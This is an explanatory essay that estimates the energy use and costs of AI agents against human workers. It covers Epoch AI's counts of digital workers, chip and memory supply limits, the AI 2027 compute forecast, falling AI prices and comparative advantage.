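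Failed attempts use energy too, so *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) argues for dividing the total energy by the number of successful tasks. In its tests, the model Mistral Small 24B finished every task but got only 76% of them right, so each success took nearly a third more energy than each attempt. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, each success takes ten times the energy of an attempt, plus the energy needed to find out which attempt worked.

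### Comparing a task with a person's work

Suppose a writer needs an hour to draft a page, and a chatbot produces a page of similar quality in one short answer. The chatbot uses 0.34 watt-hours. In that hour, the writer's brain uses about 20 watt-hours, the whole body uses 100, and an average American's share of national energy use is 9,000. The chatbot is 60, 300 or 26,000 times as efficient, depending on which of these figures one uses for the writer.

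The largest ratio includes the writer's house and car, which use energy no matter who writes the page. The comparison also assumes that the chatbot's first answer is good enough. If the writer spends ten minutes checking and correcting it, the writer's brain alone uses 3.3 watt-hours, ten times as much as the chatbot did.

For programming, whether an AI agent uses less energy than a person can depend on which human energy use is counted. If an agent uses 150 watt-hours on a coding task that takes a programmer one hour, it uses more energy than the programmer's brain or body, but only a sixtieth of an American's share of national energy use in that hour. If the same task would take the programmer an eight-hour working day, the agent uses slightly less energy than the brain does in that time, and far less than the 2,400 watt-hours the body needs over the full day and night. AI's advantage therefore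 grows with the amount of human work it can finish in a single task, provided its energy use doesn't grow as fast.

### Sharing the energy of training

Training adds to these figures, but all the copies of a model share it. Ostrovsky's estimate for a recent leading model was about 10^26 FLOP. Assume that H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed during training, and that the whole site draws twice as much power as the chips. Then

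10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 1,400 W ≈ 3.5 × 10^14 joules

or about 100 gigawatt-hours. The New Carlisle data centre could supply this in four days at full capacity. It is also as much energy as the bodies of 5,700 people use in their first 20 years, or as much as 63 Americans use in that time if one counts everything.

A person's upbringing prepares only one worker. Spread over a 40-year career, the energy the body uses in those 20 years comes to 50 watts. The equivalent for an AI agent depends on how many copies run and for how long before a better model replaces them:

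training power per agent = training energy / (number of agents × time in use)

| Agents running for a year | Training power per agent |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 114 W |
| 1 million | 11 W |
| 25 million | 0.5 W |

One gigawatt would run 25 million agents at 40 watts each. Training therefore adds very little per agent for a widely used model. Even if experiments and abandoned training runs took ten times as much energy as the final run, the total would be only about 5 watts per agent across those 25 million agents. For a model that few people use, or that its maker replaces after a month, training could take more energy than inference.

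### If every copy had to keep learning

Today's agents mostly learn on the job by keeping notes or a longer context, while their weights stay the same. People's synapses change as they work, and some jobs may require AI to change in a similar way.

The extra arithmetic needed for learning would take little power. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. For a model that uses 49 billion weights per token, learning would use about one joule per token on H100 chips, under the same assumptions as for training. An agent that learned from a million tokens a day would need an extra 12 watts on average.

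Each agent would need far more power if it had its own set of weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800 gigabytes of weights would fill three GB300 chips, which need about 7,000 watts, including their share of the data centre's other power use. That is 175 times the 40 watts an agent needs when it shares the weights with others. The chips would also spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, as they did in Luo and colleagues' test of a single agent.

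A compromise is to share most of the weights and give each agent a small set of private changes. Each agent on a GB300 now has at most 5 gigabytes of the chip's 288. Private changes equal to 0.1% of the weights would add 0.8 gigabytes per agent, which would make little difference to how many agents fit on the chip. Changes equal to 1% would add 8 gigabytes, and fewer than half as many agents would fit.

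The company could also collect what all the copies have learned and train one new model on it. Repeating the whole 100-gigawatt-hour training run every month would add only about 5 watts for each of 25 million agents. Every copy would then gain from the experience of all the others, which human workers can't do. But this works only for lessons the copies can share. An agent that must remember one client's confidential accounts would still need some private memory.

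## How many human workers the world's AI chips could stand in for

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had enough chips to run about 7 million digital workers. For comparison, the largest employer in the world has 2.1 million people. Epoch AI worked out how many tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day, then divided by the number that amounts to one person's working day. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, and its 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

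### Tokens per day and tokens per worker

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways, one of which started from the hardware. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. About 44% of them, or 480,000, ran models for users, while the rest did training and experiments. Chips that serve a model run far below their top speed, so Epoch AI assumed that they reached 5 to 30% of it, which comes to about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably took 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives roughly 20 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

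The other approach started from ChatGPT's usage, which was about 4 billion messages a day. At perhaps 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for companies that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so 19 trillion is at least plausible.

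The number of tokens a person uses is harder to estimate. People think much more than they write, so Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words per minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 79 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI therefore made a second conversion, using tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they complete take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a programmer an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output could match the work of 2.4 to 24 million workers. The median estimate of 7 million workers combines both conversions. It implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, 11 times the number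 a person would produce by thinking.

How many workers the same chips could stand in for depends on the job. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 blog post on 01.me, counts only 6.8 million digital employees, but estimates that they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. In desktop software, where an agent has to click through menus and wait for windows to load, the post estimates that agents are only as fast as people or slower. They also need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The same chips could thus stand in for a hundred times as many copywriters as data-entry clerks.

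### Why dividing by a brain gives a smaller number

Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing power by that of a brain. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, that would equal about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is "around 500×" below its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

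Working hours account for part of the gap. The division counts each brain as one worker, but a brain-like program could work three eight-hour shifts a day. Counting each shift as a worker raises the total to about 350,000 and cuts the gap to a factor of 20.

The rest comes from how much AI computes for each task. On Epoch AI's median, OpenAI's models did a person's day of work with about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain at Carlsmith's central estimate would perform 2.9 × 10^19 in eight hours. The comparison favours the AI, because it covers only work that GPT-5 could do, whereas Carlsmith was estimating how much computation would be enough to do anything a brain can. His range is also wide. Dividing by 10^13 FLOP/s per brain gives 12 million workers even without the extra shifts, and dividing by 10^17 gives about 1,200.

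The token method is better for estimating how many workers AI chips could stand in for over the next few years, because it starts from AI systems that already do some of the work. But it can't be used to estimate how much computation it will take to match the human abilities those systems still lack.

### The energy for one working day

At 700 watts each, 480,000 H100s draw 336 megawatts, or about 8 million kilowatt-hours a day. Divided among 7 million digital workers, that is 1.2 kilowatt-hours per working day of output, and *w*, the power per digital worker, is 48 watts. By Ostrovsky's figure, less than half of the power used by AI data centres reaches the chips, so including the rest roughly doubles both numbers, to 2.3 kilowatt-hours and 96 watts. A human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours in 24 hours, so at the median a digital worker used about as much energy as a person's body and five times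 as much as the brain.

The table repeats the calculation for the other conversions and for both ends of Epoch AI's interval.

| Basis | Digital workers | kWh per working day, chips only | *w*, chips only | *w* with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the 90% interval | 300 million | 0.03 | 1 W | 2 W |
| Human thinking speed | 79 million | 0.10 | 4 W | 8 W |
| METR tasks, few tokens | 24 million | 0.34 | 14 W | 28 W |
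| Median | 7 million | 1.2 | 48 W | 96 W |
| METR tasks, many tokens | 2.4 million | 3.4 | 140 W | 280 W |
| Bottom of the 90% interval | 400,000 | 20 | 840 W | 1,700 W |

Including overhead, a digital worker could have used anywhere from a tenth of the power of a human brain to 17 times that of a whole human body. Almost all of this range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens a day's work takes, so measuring power more accurately would do little to narrow it.

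Some of OpenAI's chips were newer than the H100 and did more computation per watt, so 700 watts per H100-equivalent is probably too high. But a rough check based on data-centre capacity gives a similar answer. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI. If 44% of that served users, there were 119 watts for each of the 7 million workers, or 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day. Some of that capacity may have opened after the 7 million estimate, which would make this figure too high as well.

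### How many chips the world has

The world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. These figures come from Epoch AI's database of chip sales, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If all the chips' owners had used them as OpenAI did, with 44% running models like GPT-5, the chips could have supported about 100 million digital workers.

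OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Companies such as Google and Meta divide their chips between their own AI laboratories, cloud customers and other AI products, and Epoch AI can only estimate the proportions. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

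The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than an eighth of the world's total in January.

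Computing power is a poor measure of how many agents the chips can run, because agents depend so much on memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li therefore built an index of how many agent requests each kind of chip can serve at once. The world's capacity by this index grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the chips' combined peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

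The index is based on requests that each have 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). It accounts for each chip's arithmetic speed, its memory, the speed of its links to other chips and its ability to use less precise numbers. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, provided half of the world's peak arithmetic speed by mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to run AI agents.

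By this index, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, a much smaller gain than the 41-fold difference in the AgentPerf benchmark, which favoured the newer chip. But the index estimates what the hardware should be able to do with good software. When Epoch AI compared it with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output.

Growth will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Epoch AI also expects the next chip, the Vera Rubin, to have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, far less than the 30-fold gain per megawatt in NVIDIA's own test.

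### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

In October 2026, Epoch AI replaced its count of tokens with a count of agents (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Li started with high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. He calculated how many GB300 chips could be equipped with the memory expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that by the number of agents one chip can run at once.

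For an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks show how many agents a chip can run at once. The makers of closed models don't publish this number, which is presumably why Li also used the cost of an hour of agent work.

The chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents using the most capable models. For one of these, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Stewart (2026) gives a range of 30 to 60 million in *The Epoch Brief*. The chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a company that could do a job with that model would get at least 30 times as many agents from the same hardware as with Fable 5.

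An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40 hours. Li and Bye therefore equate the most capable agents with roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents with 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. At 30 tokens per second, an agent writes 2.6 million tokens in 24 hours. The conversion behind the 7 million estimate equates that to one person's working day, so each agent would count as one worker instead of 4.2. A conversion based on human thinking speed would count each agent as 11 workers. Epoch AI's two estimates are a year apart and use different models, but much of the difference between them comes from the choice of conversion.

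Li and Bye give no figure for power, but one follows roughly from their numbers. NVIDIA reported 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300, so 1.9 billion agents would take 33 million chips. At about 2,300 watts each, including their share of the data centre, those chips would need 76 gigawatts. (If Li assumed slower agents, more would fit on each chip, and the total could be a third lower.)

| Model | Agents | Watts per agent | *w*, hour for hour | *w*, by tokens |
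|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 40 | 10 W | 40 W |
| Most capable models, high count | 171 million | 440 | 106 W | 440 W |
| Most capable models, low count | 33 million | 2,300 | 550 W | 2,300 W |

Each agent counts as 4.2 workers in the hours column and as one in the tokens column. The most capable agents draw 2 to 11 times the roughly 200 watts that DeepSeek's results suggested for a larger model with long contexts. Either leading models need much more hardware than their estimated size implies, or the estimation method, which relies partly on costs, overstates how much they need.

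### Whether agents can do whole jobs

All these numbers are estimates of how much work the hardware could do if AI were capable of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested leading models on real work, and none met its standard for an employee.

AI agents also fall far short of professionals in a test by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The center gives them projects that paid freelancers have already completed, and human judges compare the results. When the test came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, about double the score of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

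Longer projects are even harder for AI models. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which models use thousands of messages, transcripts and data files to work through projects that would last several weeks. Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

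Both tests are strict, and an employer might accept a report that misses one requirement out of twenty. The results also predate Anthropic's Fable 5.2. But 171 million agents would not fill 171 million vacancies if their work were acceptable on only one freelance project in six.

Failures also raise *w*. If only 15.8% of attempts are good enough, a *w* of 100 watts becomes about 630 watts. An employer can avoid most of this increase by giving agents only the tasks they usually get right, but then people have to do the rest.

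The amount of computing an agent uses also varies. Lee (2026), in *AI’s memory boom faces a costly reality check*, cites research in which the same model's token use differed 30-fold between attempts at the same problem. In another experiment, an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times the chip energy of an ordinary chatbot reply. Trying several solutions at once took less than half as much energy as that agent used and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. How a company organises its agents can therefore affect efficiency as much as a new generation of chips.

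The count also assumes that work can be split into independent tasks. A million agents can settle a million insurance claims, but Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents to a single hard problem brings rapidly diminishing returns.

### What limits the number of chips

An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Factories mount these together on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging, not logic dies, held back production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut the dies. Epoch AI put the world's yearly supply of these wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million.

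Memory is the hardest shortage to relieve. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary computer memory, and newer generations take nearly four times as many, according to figures from the manufacturer Micron that Lee reports. Each additional AI chip therefore reduces the memory available for phones and laptops by several times the amount it uses. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, expects demand to exceed supply by about 20% through 2030, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

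Agents make the shortage worse because they use long contexts. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents used about five times as many tokens as people in August 2026 (7.3 trillion compared with 1.4 trillion). More than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored context that the models had already read, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

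But supply is growing fast. The AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 could read about 70 million terabytes per second from memory, and Epoch AI estimates that this total is growing 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year. Some of the shipped chips may wait months for a data centre or a grid connection.

Electricity could therefore become the tighter limit. If the memory shipped through 2027 ends up in 33 million GB300-equivalents, they will need roughly 76 gigawatts of power capacity, compared with about 10 gigawatts for all AI chips in January 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for its own data centres in 2027 is in the "low double digits" of gigawatts. Li and Bye warn that construction and other delays could hold up the hardware.

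Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects both shortages to last. In interviews reported by 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, and 张, in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, he forecasts several years of scarce memory and says that grid limits are pushing data centres to build their own power plants. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic alone to have more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. He also thinks that more than half of new computing power will go into space by 2040, but less than 1% by 2030. Companies can buy gas turbines, at extra cost, when the grid is too slow, but high-bandwidth memory currently has no substitute. Memory is therefore the more likely limit through 2027, though power could become the limit if memory makers finish enough new factories.

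Customers could also want fewer agents than the chips can run. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the hardware, serving paying users at current prices, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading AI companies' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Either prices will fall, or many chips will do something else, such as training.

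### Powering a billion office workers

Suppose AI becomes able to do all the work of a billion office workers, about the number of knowledge workers in the world. Based on the estimates above, it would need roughly a billion times *w* in power.

A low value for *w* is 10 watts, for an efficient open model that does as much work per hour as a person. A middle value is 100 watts. This is close to Epoch AI's median for 2025 with overhead included, the best case for the most capable models in 2026, and the 90 watts for a developer's agents in Bahi's database. A high value is 1,000 watts, for a very large model that works no faster than a person or often has to start again.

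The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of around 3,500 gigawatts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 10 W | 100 W | 1,000 W |
| Power for a billion workers | 10 GW | 100 GW | 1,000 GW |
| Share of world electricity | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |
| GB300 chips | 4 million | 43 million | 430 million |
| Date, if AI's power doubles every year | start of 2027 | spring of 2030 | summer of 2033 |
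| Date, if it grows by half every year | autumn of 2027 | spring of 2033 | start of 2039 |

The dates are based on a starting point of 10 gigawatts in January 2026 and the assumption that half of AI's power runs agents. Doubling every year would be slower than OpenAI's plans to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 12 in 2027, which would be 2.5-fold growth a year.

In the low case, the hardware to replace a billion office workers will exist almost as soon as a model can do their jobs. The middle case needs about a third more chips than the memory shipped through 2027 could equip. It also needs 3% of the world's electricity, which is large for one industry but not unprecedented. In the high case, AI would need more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Utilities could not supply that within a few years, so AI's inefficiency would hold back the replacement of office workers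 even if AI could fully do their jobs.

The table keeps *w* fixed, but *w* will change. If it halved every year while the power supply doubled, the number of digital workers would quadruple annually. Even starting from 1,000 watts, the number would then reach a billion in late 2029, with about 70 gigawatts. Li's index grew 4.6-fold in a year for the same workload, slightly faster than this fourfold rate, though that growth included an unusually good generation of chips.

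For a fixed level of ability, *w* has probably been falling by more than half each year. Patel estimates that intelligence per watt improves about 40-fold each year, though this figure also includes gains from better models. But companies rarely keep the level of ability fixed. Patel says that when a better model comes out, a task that took SemiAnalysis 100,000 tokens may take 25,000, and the firm's spending falls for a week. Spending then climbs to a new high as staff find work that the old model couldn't do.

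The first model that can do a whole office job may be larger than today's models and use more reasoning tokens, so its *w* could start high and fall later. For its first year or two, a shortage of chips could limit it to the most valuable jobs.

### The AI 2027 forecast of copies and speeds

The *Compute Forecast* in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicts that the leading AI company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, and together they would use only 6% of the company's computing power. The world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips and use 62 gigawatts for AI.

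The hardware part of the forecast looks good so far. If the total grew 2.6-fold a year from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, it would reach about 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast is based on 620 watts per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's totals for January 2026 give about 670.

Suppose the leading company owned a fifth of the world's AI chips and ran the copies on 6 percent of its share. Those chips would draw about 740 megawatts, or 740 watts per copy. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person and never rests does as many hours of thinking as 210 full-time employees, so *w* would be 3.5 watts, about a sixth of what a brain uses.

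Li's estimates imply that the same 1.2% of the world's chips could run between 400,000 and 2 million agents using the most capable models of 2026, so the forecast of a million copies was about right. But the forecast also assumed that each copy would write 500 words per second, which is nearly 700 tokens per second. Agents in such estimates usually write a few dozen tokens per second, so the forecast assumed a speed perhaps 20 times that of an ordinary agent now.

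On ordinary AI chips, that much extra speed would take far more than 20 times the power, because fewer agents can share each chip. *AI 2027* avoids this by assuming that the company will use specialised inference chips and make its algorithms much more efficient by the end of 2027. If neither happens, the company could still run about a million copies, but they would think only about twice as fast as people by the forecast's measure. A project that takes a week in the scenario would then take several months.

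## Whether AI must be as efficient as a person to be cheaper

An employer choosing between a person and an AI system compares their costs, and electricity is cheap. In an online discussion with Cannell, Byrnes pointed out that a machine as capable as a person could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. A thousand brains use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25 an hour.

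Dividing an hourly wage by the price of a kilowatt-hour gives the power at which electricity alone would cost as much as the worker. The last column of the table shows this as *w*, which is a third as large because it spreads eight hours of work over 24.

| Hourly wage | Power while working | Multiple of a brain's power | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 kW | 500 | 3.3 kW |
| $7.25 | 72.5 kW | 3,600 | 24 kW |
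| $15 | 150 kW | 7,500 | 50 kW |
| $50 | 500 kW | 25,000 | 167 kW |
| $120 | 1,200 kW | 60,000 | 400 kW |

Even the high estimate of *w* for a digital office worker, 1,000 watts, is well below the top row. The electricity for a day's work would cost $2.40.

A machine could still be too inefficient to pass this test. Cannell and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that an AI using a billion times as much energy as a brain would be impractical, but that one using 100 or 1,000 times as much would not be. Cannell thinks AI could not compete with people if it used 10,000 times as much, which would cost $20 an hour in electricity. With Stiefel and Coggan's efficiency factor, matching one brain would cost $32 billion an hour.

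### Why chips matter more than joules

Cannell objected mainly that electricity is only part of the cost. In 2022 he estimated that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on about one megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per agent. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per agent. Renting the hardware, with power included, would cost about $5,000 a year on a cheap marketplace and at least $20,000 for data-centre chips.

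At those prices Cannell saw little or no advantage over low-paid manual workers, and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. He expected even the tenfold advantage to shrink, because demand for chips would push their price up sharply until factories could make more. Kokotajlo replied that an agent costing $20,000 a year would not change the economy if it were duller than a dull person, but that a little more research would produce agents smarter than a smart person for the same price. An agent can also work all 168 hours of the week, so $20,000 a year comes to $2.28 an hour.

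Byrnes expects the world to run short of chips long before it runs short of electricity to power them, and Cannell agreed that chip production was by far the tighter limit at the time.

Chips still cost more than the electricity they use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars. If a GB300 costs $40,000 and lasts four years, it costs $10,000 a year. Including its share of the data centre's power use, it draws about 2,300 watts, or about 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At the assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $2,000. It would cost as much as the chip only if the price rose fivefold, to 50 cents.

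On these figures, a company that halved the chip's electricity use would save $1,000 a year. If it instead doubled the chip's output, it would save $6,000 on the same amount of work. The two improvements usually go together, because a task that takes half the chip time also takes about half the energy. When increasing output means using more energy per task, the company should favour output. Running the chip at 20% more power to get 10% more work would add $400 to the electricity bill and produce work that would otherwise cost $1,200.

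Cannell expects energy's share of the cost to grow as chips improve more slowly and stay in use longer. If the GB300 lasted ten years, electricity would be a third of the total cost instead of a sixth.

His prediction about scarcity has partly come true. By July, top-end chips and high-bandwidth memory had sold out through 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026), and Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA earns a relatively high margin on its chips. Chip prices could go much higher. Suppose one GB300 ran an agent that could fully replace office workers who cost $50,000 a year each. An agent working nonstop would replace 4.2 of them and save $210,000 a year, more than 17 times what the chip and its electricity cost. Employers would bid against each other for such chips, and most of the saving could end up with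 the companies that make or own them. While chips stayed that expensive, employing people in lower-paid jobs would be cheaper than using a chip.

### How fast the price is falling

AI companies' prices have to cover research, training and idle capacity as well as hardware and electricity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Epoch AI's median for a person's working day was 2.7 million tokens. Writing that many would cost $54, or $6.75 an hour over eight hours, while the electricity for a digital worker's day costs about 23 cents. The model also has to read, and in the median GitHub Copilot request, the new input would cost four times as much as the output at these prices, so the total could be $30 an hour or more.

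These prices are falling quickly. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks: two in mathematics and one each of PhD-level science questions, chess puzzles and puzzles in unfamiliar games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date and counted what it cost to run, including all the tokens it used.

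In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach a score of 75% on the science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for four hundredths of a cent, 725 times less. (The score is adjusted for guessing, so 75% means that about 81% of the answers were right.)

How fast the price falls depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that prices fell 7 to 10-fold a year for the games and 16 to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else sells.

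Better hardware accounts for only a little of this fall in price. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's GB300 does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 from 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year. The rest must come from smaller models, better software, shorter answers and lower profit margins. Only some of these changes reduce energy use, so *w* has probably fallen more slowly than the price.

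A 13-fold yearly fall is also the best case for a customer. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that companies may train models specifically for the tests, that a good score is not the same as useful work, and that customers don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, the economist Nils Lehr added that AI companies sell at a loss, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall.

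In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured a slower fall, of 5 to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found one slower still. Across about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers, the price of a token from a model of given quality roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest model that is good enough. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those that models may have seen in training changed its yearly rate by two thirds.

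### Why the newest abilities can still be expensive

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much the best AI costs for each hour of human work it replaces. He used a METR chart that shows how long a task each model can complete at different levels of spending on tokens, with length measured in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an hourly cost, which he compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

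Each model has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest, and longer tasks cost more per hour. The lowest cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Costs were much higher near the limit of the models' abilities, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. An employer would pay these rates for an agent that fails half the time, so each success would cost at least twice as much.

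Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest points. Ord regards this as moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising, and expects practical use to fall further behind METR's headline results. He cautions that the chart covers few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so those models' true costs may be several times lower.

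Prices in 2026 fit the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis' main test, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. It also reports that mid-tier models delivered about 90% of the best models' capability for a sixth of the cost.

Emberson and Roodman track the price of a fixed ability over time, while Ord looks at the cost of a harder task with each new model. Suppose the first AI that can audit a small company costs $1,000 per audit. A year later, a cheaper model does the same audit for $77, and a new top model can audit a bank for $5,000. The price of a small audit has fallen 13-fold, but the hardest audit AI can do costs five times as much as the hardest one did a year earlier.

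An AI that can do a job may therefore be too expensive for a while. If its cost starts at *k* times the worker's and falls by a factor of *r* each year, then

years until AI is cheaper = log *k* / log *r*

If o3 costs $350 an hour and the worker costs $120, *k* is about 3. o3 will match the worker's cost in five months if its price falls 13-fold a year, or in eight months if it falls 4.7-fold. An AI that starts at 100 times the worker's cost would take just under two years at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. These waits matter to the worker and the employer, but they are much shorter than the decades that some people predict based on energy use.

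### When computing sets the wage

Scarce chips could keep people in work even after AI can do their jobs. The clearest account of how this would happen is by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) His model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing, and that computing will keep growing without limit. For each kind of work,

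work done = hours of human labour + computing used / *α*

where *α* is the amount of computing it takes to replace one hour of a person's work. An employer would not pay more for the hour than for the computing that could replace it, so

hourly wage ≤ price of a unit of computing × *α*

This is Byrnes's comparison, but it uses the full price of computing instead of the price of electricity. The less efficient AI is at a job, the higher *α* is and the more the job can pay.

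Suppose a travel company needs as much translation as 100 people can do and as much trip planning as 20 people can do. One chip can replace ten translators, but it takes 20 chips to replace one planner. The company has 20 employees, who can do either job, and AI does the rest.

| What the 20 employees do | Chips for translation | Chips for planning | Total chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 400 | 408 |
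| Planning | 10 | 0 | 10 |

AI could do all the work with 410 chips. The employees would save two of those chips by translating and 400 by planning, so they should plan. Economists call this comparative advantage, because people do the work that saves the most computing, even if AI can do everything they do. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of an employee's planning is worth up to $40 and an hour of translation up to 20 cents.

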